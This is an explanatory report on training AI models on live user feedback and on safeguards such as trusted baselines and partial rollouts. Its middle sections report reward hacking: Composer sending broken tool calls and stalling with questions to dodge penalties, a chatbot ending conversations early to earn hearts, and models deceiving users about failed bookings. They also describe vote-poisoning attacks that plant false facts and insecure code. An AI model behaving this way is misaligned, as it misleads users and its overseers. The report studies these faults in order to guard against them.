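# Safeguards for training an AI model on its own live users

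## How a model is trained on its own live users

Training on live users is a way of improving an AI model after its release. The developer records how people react to the model's output, converts those reactions into a score, and adjusts the model to earn a higher score. The developer then releases the adjusted version to the same people and uses their reactions for the next round of training. Recommendation systems for news, videos and advertisements have long been trained this way. The practice remains uncommon for large language models, which produce text or code. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor whose makers have released new versions of its AI models every few hours.

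At that pace, a fault can reach every user before anyone has examined it closely. As safeguards, developers can start from a version they already trust, limit how much one update may change, test each new version, cap the losses they will accept, release to a few users first, and keep an earlier version ready. The mechanics of the training loop determine what each safeguard can do.

### One turn of the loop

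Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit from every keystroke and cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's servers can therefore log a huge number of suggestions, each with the code it was based on and whether the programmer accepted it.

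Cursor then turns each verdict into a reward signal, the number that training tries to increase. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. That average is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so a model that maximises this reward will show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

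Chat gives a less clear signal, because a dissatisfied user usually just complains in the next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes comparing the model's original answer with the answer it would have given had it already seen the complaint, and training towards the second. The experiments used WildChat, a collection of logged conversations, so they did not test a live loop. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) raises a problem for any such method. One message can imply several changes, each right only under certain conditions, or it can give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A user who writes "shorter, please" may want only this answer shortened, or all answers to similar questions, and other users may want the opposite.

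Next the developer changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The result is a candidate, a new version that has not yet replaced the incumbent, the version serving users now. If the candidate passes whatever tests the developer runs, it replaces the incumbent. This replacement counts as one update, however many small weight adjustments went into it. The next batch of data comes from people using the new version.

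Jain reported that the Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. This suggests that, at equal traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't calculate the drop in bad suggestions without an absolute accept rate.

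### Measuring the change between two versions

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability for a given input. Its expected reward is the average reward of its responses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix and only three responses are possible (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Response | Average reward | Probability, incumbent | Probability, candidate |
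|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ask a question | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Explain, no edit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The incumbent's expected reward is 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.23. The candidate's is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no response in common. Here the set "edit the code" has the largest difference, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. So if any of these responses turns out to be harmful, the update has raised its probability by at most 0.20.

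KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the same gap through ratios. For each response, take the logarithm of the candidate's probability divided by the incumbent's, then average over the responses the candidate gives:

KL(candidate ‖ incumbent) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.085

The KL divergence is zero only when the policies are equal, and swapping the two policies changes its value, here to about 0.092. It is also very sensitive to new responses. If the candidate gives a probability of 1% to a response to which the incumbent gives zero probability, this KL divergence is infinite, while the total variation distance may be as low as 0.01.

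A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. Many open-source programs use a formula that is steady when two policies are close, but its variance becomes extremely large as they move apart, which is when a developer most needs a reliable estimate. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a KL term that restrains the model during training and explains why the team estimates it with the plain average of the log ratios instead.

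### Why the method pushes towards frequent releases

Tab's training rests on the policy gradient theorem. In Jain's notation, with policy π, weights θ, situation s, response a and reward R, the theorem gives the direction in which the expected reward J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

For each response, the formula takes the change in weights that would make the response more likely and multiplies it by the reward the response earned. The E stands for the average of these products over responses that the policy itself produces. Such responses are called on-policy data because they come from the same version of the model that is being trained.

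After a single update, the logs no longer qualify because they come from the old version of the model. In the example above, the old version edited in half the cases and earned an average reward of 0.23, while the new version would edit in 70% of cases and earn 0.30. A gradient computed from the old log without correction weights each response by how often the old version gave it. Developers can reweight old records to correct for this, but the correction gets noisier as the versions' behavior diverges. The direct remedy is to release the new version to users and collect new data. Jain said Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next step, and wanted to make that time much shorter.

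There is some evidence that fresh data from outside the company is valuable. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had small language models play two text-based puzzle games, extract lessons from the attempts, absorb the lessons into their weights, and play again. Lessons helped much more reliably when they came from the same model that was being trained, a consistency the researchers call critical. But the study used game maps in place of users, so it did not test the method with people, who can get annoyed, flattered or misled.

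While developers test a candidate model, users keep producing data from the incumbent, and those data are already slightly stale for the candidate. Thorough safety testing therefore lowers training quality as well as taking time.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Software in the editor records users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version, converts them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions,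 to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four versions in a day.

The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues still call the objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. Stale data would make this harder, and would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where more of it helps.

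For evidence of benefit they offer an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time and compares the outcomes. It concerned Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are also the company's own figures, reported without sample sizes or margins of error. All three show improvement, but none measures harm. If nobody notices a security hole in an edit, the edit stays in the codebase just as a sound one would.

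Composer 2 learned mainly from simulated coding tasks, in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions but without the human user. Training on live users supplements this. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer who directs it, and that models of users introduce their own errors. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. This is another reason to learn from real use, and a reason to be cautious about any pre-release test run in a simulation.

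### Neighbouring practices, and who does this now

Most developers use feedback far more slowly. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) describes both a slow loop and the fast one at Cursor. In the slow loop, the team uses users' ratings, comments and A/B tests to find where a model is weak, builds harder tasks and better evaluations from them, and then trains the next named model. User behaviour shapes that model too, but people choose what to take from it, and weeks or months pass between versions.

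A chatbot can remember its user without being trained on that user. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of leading models stay fixed after release, and that "memory" consists of notes in a separate database that the model can look up. A bad note is easy to delete, but nobody can remove a single bad lesson from the weights in the same way. The article also gives the standard reason for keeping the weights fixed. If every piece of feedback changed them, malicious users could teach the model racism, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it lose its original training.

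In the live loop, Composer's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and Cursor updates the model by replacing one finished version with another. Most safeguards depend on having time before each replacement to test the new version, hold it back or keep a copy of the old one.

Some companies want to shorten the time between updates. Trajectory, a startup that trains models for other businesses on feedback from their products, currently updates them weekly and aims to do so hourly or at every interaction, according to MediaPost. Its early customers include the legal-software company Harvey. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has opened its platform to the public, and that its founders call their method safer than autonomous self-improvement because people keep control of the training. It is hard to see how people would keep that control if a model were updated at every interaction. In *Scaling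 up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026), a founder of Trajectory, lists divergence and deployment among the problems that long tool-using sessions bring.

Cursor remains the clearest public example of a loop measured in hours, but its account of the Composer loop dates from before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and may not describe current practice. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the product's renaming as Grok Build on 30 November but does not mention live training. For the newer Composer 2.5, Cursor credits more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Google's "sleep" method, which moves what a model picked up during use into its long-term weights, is published research, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discusses its release in a product only as a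 possibility.

### How the optimiser can fail, and what a failure costs

The optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights, can go wrong in three ways.

When a model is trained on its live users, the reward is a proxy for what they want, and training raises the reward even when the two no longer match. Composer, for example, learned to avoid penalties without doing better work.

An update can be too large or too noisy. Suppose one lifts Tab's accept rate from 25% to 25.5%. Under Jain's simplified reward, the average per suggestion shown rises by 0.005. Over 10,000 suggestions, chance alone typically shifts that average by about 0.004, so a real gain is hard to distinguish from luck. Over a million suggestions, the noise falls to 0.0004. More data do not help if the update is too large, because the incumbent's data cover behaviour near its own and provide little evidence about a policy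 far from it.

A decline can also go unnoticed, because the tests may not cover the behaviour that got worse or the drop may be too small to stand out. Test errors have many chances to accumulate when a developer releases several times a day.

A remedy for one of these need not touch the others. Small, precise steps towards a bad target still arrive there.

The total harm from a faulty update is roughly the harm per affected request, multiplied by the number of affected requests per hour and the hours until someone corrects the fault. If a fault spoiled one Tab request in 10,000, then at 400 million requests a day it would spoil about 1,700 an hour, or 3,300 over a two-hour cycle and 280,000 over a week. A fast loop can deliver a repair within hours if someone has noticed the fault. Until the repair arrives, the faulty version also produces the data used to train its successor.

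## How user feedback can mislead the training

If the reward leaves out something users want, even an optimiser that works correctly will find behaviour that earns a high reward but serves users badly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call never earned a negative reward.

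Invented numbers show why the model could benefit from a broken call. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded example adds nothing to the policy gradient, which has the same effect as a reward of zero, so a broken call is better than trying. On a task with a 70% chance, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.4 and remains the better choice. The model therefore benefited from broken calls only on hard tasks, where users most needed a real attempt. The reward had no penalty for not trying, which Cursor fixed by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the invented numbers, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than the average for any attempt with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem or how many users it affected.

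The second case was subtler. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and it gets no penalty for code it doesn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, since it wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. However rarely Composer edited, asking still scored higher than a risky edit, and the reward did not account for work left undone. The team noticed when monitoring showed the share of responses with an edit falling steeply, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. They have not published the new formula.

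Tab's simplified reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but that zero was deliberately chosen to set the point at which Tab should stay silent. Nobody had chosen such a point for Composer.

### Whether real users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will complain, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't fully capture what users want. In the first Composer case, the pipeline threw out the examples that could have exposed the fault. In the second, the team learned of the bad behavior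 from a separate monitor while the reward was still encouraging it.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommendation system whose developers replaced a reward model, a separate model that predicts how users will react, with users' actual reactions, partly to reduce reward hacking. In live A/B tests, watch time rose by 0.61% with real feedback and 0.54% with the reward model. But the feedback signal depends partly on viewing duration, so higher watch time doesn't show that the reward hacking stopped. The system could also raise watch time by keeping people watching videos they later regret.

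A live test at Meta is harder to reconcile with Cursor's argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to win Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team trained a reward model to predict them. They made three versions of the chatbot, giving the reward model's prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and released them to randomly chosen users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

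| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The most heavily trained version of the model began saying goodbye to users who had not finished talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

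Even with real users, the version with the worst hacking received the most Love reactions. Much of the gain probably came from its warmer tone rather than from the farewells, and the gain was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra Love reactions per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues found the fault by reading conversations and counting words, not from the users' reactions. Across ten earlier model versions, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95, so a developer could use the prediction to screen new versions. Han and colleagues rightly warn against using it alone, because a developer who did so would have approved the version that kept saying goodbye.

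User ratings of Claude, Anthropic's model, suggest that people notice some harms more readily than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher thumbs-up rate than average. When a distortion had actually occurred, the rate was still above average for distorted beliefs about reality, but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. One plausible explanation is that people can regret something they did, but a false belief feels like any other belief to the person who holds it. Flattery can also win approval, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

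Cursor's argument therefore holds when users can see the outcome before they react. A programmer notices a crash immediately, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and most feedback reaches Composer within an hour of the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. That would help only with faults users can see in the finished work.

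### When customers thank the model for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a small version of the loop for up to a simulated year. Each "life" began with a Qwen3 language model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than a commercial chatbot. The model attempted 30 tasks each day. Each night, a judge chose which attempts the model would learn from, and training adjusted a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stayed fixed. The 127 lives took place in two test environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. In τ²-bench, it handles customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Regular exams used tasks the model never trained on.

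Kongsilp mainly varied the judge. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the WebShop score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Five lives continued for a year with a self-judge that also received the user's comments. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. Changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline.

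The alternative was a second model that read the user's reaction and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. This reader was frozen, so the learner could not alter it. Kongsilp built three versions. The second was used with simulated shoppers who were often polite about failure, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night. Each of those three had learned from one to three warm farewells. In one case, the learner had bought nothing, the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave the attempt the highest score.

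A more careful third version had a different problem on τ²-bench. Customers there see only the conversation, not the database that records whether their booking changed, so they can sincerely thank the model after it has failed. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's exam success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days.

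That figure overstates the harm from feedback alone, because success also fell to 13% when the judge had the true outcome. About three quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, and the model's other skills appear to have faded. With three lives under each judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, which the model practised under both judges. Success there was 35% with the true outcome and 2% with customer reactions.

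Kongsilp also found that, among the 97 two-week WebShop lives in which the model had learned anything, those with a larger share of failures among the lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Kongsilp calls this partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, because all lives start from about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives that relied on a reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and in that life the model never learned anything.

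The study has one author, whose company paid for it and owns the code. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the behaviour of the WebShop shoppers. The WebShop "collapse" was also a narrow failure, in which the model stopped completing purchases. These models learned from a handful of lessons a night, so one bad lesson had a large effect. Composer's batches of billions of tokens would dilute a stray error, but not a mistake that most users make, such as approving work they can't check.

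### Users who mislead the model on purpose

Some users may give false feedback deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user could plant content in a model that serves everyone. Such an attacker can only send prompts and vote on the model's answers, and they vote up the ones that contain the content they want to spread.

The researchers trained open models of about seven billion parameters on a mix of such votes and ordinary feedback. In a multiple-choice test, the models' acceptance of false claims about invented things rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The same approach planted fake financial news in the models and made them write insecure code more often. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

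Malicious votes can mislead the model even when ordinary votes far outnumber them. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake news in 73% of cases, compared with 34% when there were no malicious votes. The absolute number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suspect that this is because malicious votes all move the weights in the same direction, while ordinary votes are about other things and don't counteract them.

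The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Invented facts appeared only after thousands of malicious votes, and in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 votes were malicious. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after about 200 malicious votes in a set of 2,000. This is probably because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely. All these experiments used fixed sets of feedback. A live loop with very large batches might dilute malicious votes better within a single update, but it would also give an attacker many more updates to influence.

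### Harm that the average hides

Honest feedback from a minority can also teach a model to do harm. Suppose 2% of users rate a harmful answer at 0.9 and a sound one at 0.5, and the model learns to give the harmful answer only to those users. The average rating rises by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. An A/B test would show a slight improvement even though the 2% were worse off.

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded the model for encouraging destructive behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from hints about their character. It encouraged destructive behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In a booking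 task, where users could not see that the booking tool had returned an error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

The model in that experiment could tell the two kinds of user apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when a model can't. They trained another small model to comfort simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame in a dispute. The Reddit community had found half of the posters at fault.

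The model cleared more people of blame in general, not just those who wanted reassurance. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who wanted reassurance, the share of at-fault posters it cleared rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share cleared rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who made no request.

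Two measures from signal detection theory describe the change. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model clears, F the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. As the share of reassurance-seekers went from zero to half, c fell by about 0.46 and d′ did not fall, so the model became more lenient without getting worse at telling the groups apart. A drop of that size in c would raise the share of at-fault posters it clears from a third to about half.

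When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model largely switched to targeting. It then cleared at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found is therefore one of two possible outcomes, and it may be more likely when a model has access to a user's history.

These users were simulated too, and the main results come from one small model. Five of six usable public models trained for empathy also cleared more at-fault posters of blame than their base models did, even though the posters had asked for honesty. These models differ from their base models in other ways, so the empathy training may not be the cause. As in the earlier experiment, standard tests of flattery and empathy mostly did not detect the change.

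### Protecting the reward signal

The obvious defense against planted votes is to cap how much one account can contribute. Findings by Hillel and colleagues suggest that the cap should limit the number of votes rather than their share, and should count them over a long period. With a cap of five votes per update and a new version every five hours, one account could still cast 100 votes in just over four days. Someone with twenty accounts could cast that many in one update. A cap also does not address the problems of polite customers or a susceptible minority, since each of them contributes an ordinary amount.

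The training can skip reactions that are hard to interpret. Kongsilp's third reader first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if so. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

With the third reader, four of the five WebShop lives were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. But the model learned from only about two attempts a day instead of twenty, and by day 60 those four lives had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp does not know why they fell. The comparison also somewhat favors the third reader, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing how the same simulated shoppers had misled the second.

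Ignoring unclear reactions can also create the same loophole as in Composer's training. In a loop that punishes failures, an ignored reaction counts as zero, just as a discarded tool call did. A model could therefore avoid penalties by learning to respond in ways that draw unclear reactions. Developers who ignore such reactions need to track what share they ignore and whether it grows from one version to the next.

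Filtering out harmful conversations has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues had a second model veto them before training, which often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations but improved scores on safety tests, making a harmful model look safer. For Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a charming but unhelpful answer gets no credit for them.

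Developers can also keep an outcome out of the training and use it only as a check. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions. People may click on a suggestion that the assistant can't answer or that misdescribes a product, so the team used clicks only to start the training and to select examples. For the reward, another model scored whether each suggestion was answerable, factual and informative. The team multiplied the three scores, so a zero on any one made the whole reward zero.

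In a live comparison with an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning, the number of buyers rose by 6.2% and the number of orders by 8.5%. Neither figure was part of the reward, so the model had not learned to inflate them directly. But both measure outcomes for the company, and they would include anyone who bought the wrong product.

A measure usually has to be more specific to show harm to users. Zhang and colleagues found the lowered bar only by separating at-fault posters from the rest and adding a request for honesty. Kongsilp proposes looking at what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because politeness does not affect those actions. This evidence takes time to arrive. If a customer returns a purchase after a week, a loop with a five-hour cycle may already have released more than thirty newer versions, each trained on data from the one before.

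## Starting from a trusted baseline

If evidence of a fault can arrive thirty versions late, developers need a baseline, which is a fixed, trusted earlier version whose behaviour they already know. They measure losses against it and can return to it. It is also a safe place to start training, because a new model that behaves exactly like the baseline adds no new harm at first.

### What makes a baseline trustworthy

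A trusted baseline needs a track record with the same users and the same kind of work. A model that has served web developers well for months has no track record with people who write software for pacemakers, and good scores on simulated tasks don't give it one.

The record also needs a margin of error. Suppose users accepted the baseline's answer in 40% of 10,000 independent sessions. With s for the standard deviation and n for the number of sessions, the usual 95% lower bound on the true rate is

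mean − 1.645 × s/√n = 0.40 − 1.645 × 0.49/100 ≈ 0.392

Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe three ways to compute such bounds for recommendation systems at Adobe in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*. They tested the methods on skewed data, allowing each bound to exceed the true mean in 5% of trials. The bound from the method with the fewest assumptions never exceeded it in 100,000 trials, so that method is safe but very pessimistic. The formula above, a t-test, was also too conservative with few samples. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to see how much the mean varies, kept the error rate near 5% throughout.

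Detecting rare harms takes far more data. If reviewers check 10,000 sessions and find no harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so that rate would mean 120,000 harmful suggestions daily.

Finally, the developer has to store the whole serving system, because the same weights behave differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), output filter or search tool. If the developer restores the old weights but uses a new prompt, the resulting system is untested.

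### Starting with identical behaviour

The simplest way to start is to copy the weights that now serve users. Before the first training step, the total variation distance between the copy and the original is zero. But if the original has already drifted from the trusted baseline, the copy will have the same drift.

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies by

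W + BA

Here A and B are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Developers usually fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the first version gives exactly the baseline's answers. Training can still begin because the gradient for B depends on A, whereas if both matrices started at zero, neither would change.

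Switching the adapter off restores the original weights. But an adapter can change the model's behaviour a lot while it is on, even if it has few trainable weights. Some of Kongsilp's shopping models, which also used adapters, collapsed after one night.

Neither method works if the existing system is a set of hand-written rules or a model of a different design. In that case, the learner can start by imitating the existing system. Microsoft built an imitation phase, called apprentice mode, into Personalizer, a cloud service that learned which article, product or layout to show each user. The application sent Personalizer a list of options with its own choice at the top. In apprentice mode, Personalizer always returned that top choice, so users saw no change. Meanwhile, its model was trained to predict the choice from the data.

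Microsoft advised switching to online mode, where the model makes the decisions, once the model matched the existing logic 60–80% of the time. Reaching that level might take about 50,000 past events. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* gives a different threshold, 75–85%, and explains that rewards had no effect on training during the apprenticeship. The model could therefore approach the old system's performance but never exceed it. A poor match could reveal missing or badly designed input data. The method worked poorly when human editors picked articles for reasons that the data didn't record.

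Apprentice mode is a good check that the model can learn, but it doesn't make a full switch safe. A model that matches the baseline 70% of the time will choose differently in the other 30% of cases on the first day after the switch, and users never saw those choices in apprentice mode. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward could drop by as much as 0.30.

Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer instances in September 2023 and recommended an open-source replacement. Mynavi News' *Microsoft製品が相次ぎサポート終了、10月・11月の対象製品一覧と終了日* (2026) lists the service as discontinued on 1 October 2026.

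### Giving the candidate a share of requests

A developer can limit the damage from an untested candidate by sending it only a random share β of requests and leaving the rest to the baseline. Let J_b be the baseline's average reward and J_c the candidate's. The average over all requests is (1 − β)J_b + βJ_c, so the loss compared with serving only the baseline is

J_b − [(1 − β)J_b + βJ_c] = β(J_b − J_c)

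With rewards between 0 and 1, J_b − J_c is at most 1, so the average loss is at most β. If the baseline earns 0.40, giving the candidate a 5% share lowers the average reward by at most 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. The developer can know this without testing the candidate, because the limit holds however badly the training went.

The average is small because most users are never served by the candidate. On Tab, a 5% share would still be 20 million requests a day, and a bad candidate could give poor results on all of them. The reward scale also doesn't show how severe a harm is, since a useless answer and a deleted database can both score zero.

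The calculation assumes that requests are independent, which isn't true of the steps in a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and the system chooses at random between the candidate and the baseline before each one. With β at 5%, the chance that the candidate takes at least one step is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Choosing once per session keeps the share of sessions exposed to the candidate at 5%. Even then, if the candidate corrupts a file that the baseline has to edit the next day, part of the loss occurs in the baseline's sessions. The bound then no longer holds, and the candidate will look better against the baseline than it should.

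### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A random share treats every request alike, although the logs may hold plenty of evidence about some actions and almost none about others. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use that difference. Their method trains on a fixed set of logs that the baseline produced:

1. Count how often the logs contain each action in each situation.
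2. Set a threshold. Any action with a lower count keeps the baseline's probability.
3. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated value.
4. If actions affect later situations, estimate the values again under the new policy and repeat until it stops changing.

The table uses probabilities and values from an example by Laroche and colleagues. The counts are invented, with a threshold of 5.

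| Action | Times seen | Estimated value | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (kept) |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 (kept) |

Ordinary training would put all the probability on D based on four observations. The new policy instead moves B's share to C and leaves A and D unchanged, which raises the estimated average from 2.6 to 3.0. That shifts 40% of the total probability in one step, so the method does not limit the size of an update.

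A variant lets training lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In the example, A falls to 0 and C rises to 0.8. This variant did better in most of the experiments, although the proof of safety doesn't cover it. But in a live loop, once A is at zero, users never see it again, so no new data can correct an estimate based on two observations.

For the main method, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than ζ:

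ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) ln(2 · S · K · 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here N is the threshold, S the number of situations, K the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward, and γ the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. One of their tests was a small maze with 25 squares and four moves, where V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With a threshold of 20, which they used, and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, but no policy in that maze can lose more than 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each move the method may optimise in each square.

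The case for the method rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets per setting and looked at the worst 1% of runs. In the maze, ordinary training sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because the baseline had made some moves only once or twice. With a threshold of 20, baseline bootstrapping avoided this and still came close to the best possible policy when data were plentiful. In randomly generated environments with a strong baseline, it was the only method tested that stayed safe in the worst runs. With a weak baseline, it was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary training did better.

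Later work relaxes two of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a limit that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the logs when nobody can write it down, for example because people supervised the decisions.

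Language models are harder because users rarely send exactly the same prompt twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one and the method would copy the baseline everywhere. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues counted similar situations instead, using the distance between positions and speeds, and again improved on the baseline. Similarity between prompts is less reliable, since "delete the test database" and "delete the database" differ by one word but can have very different consequences.

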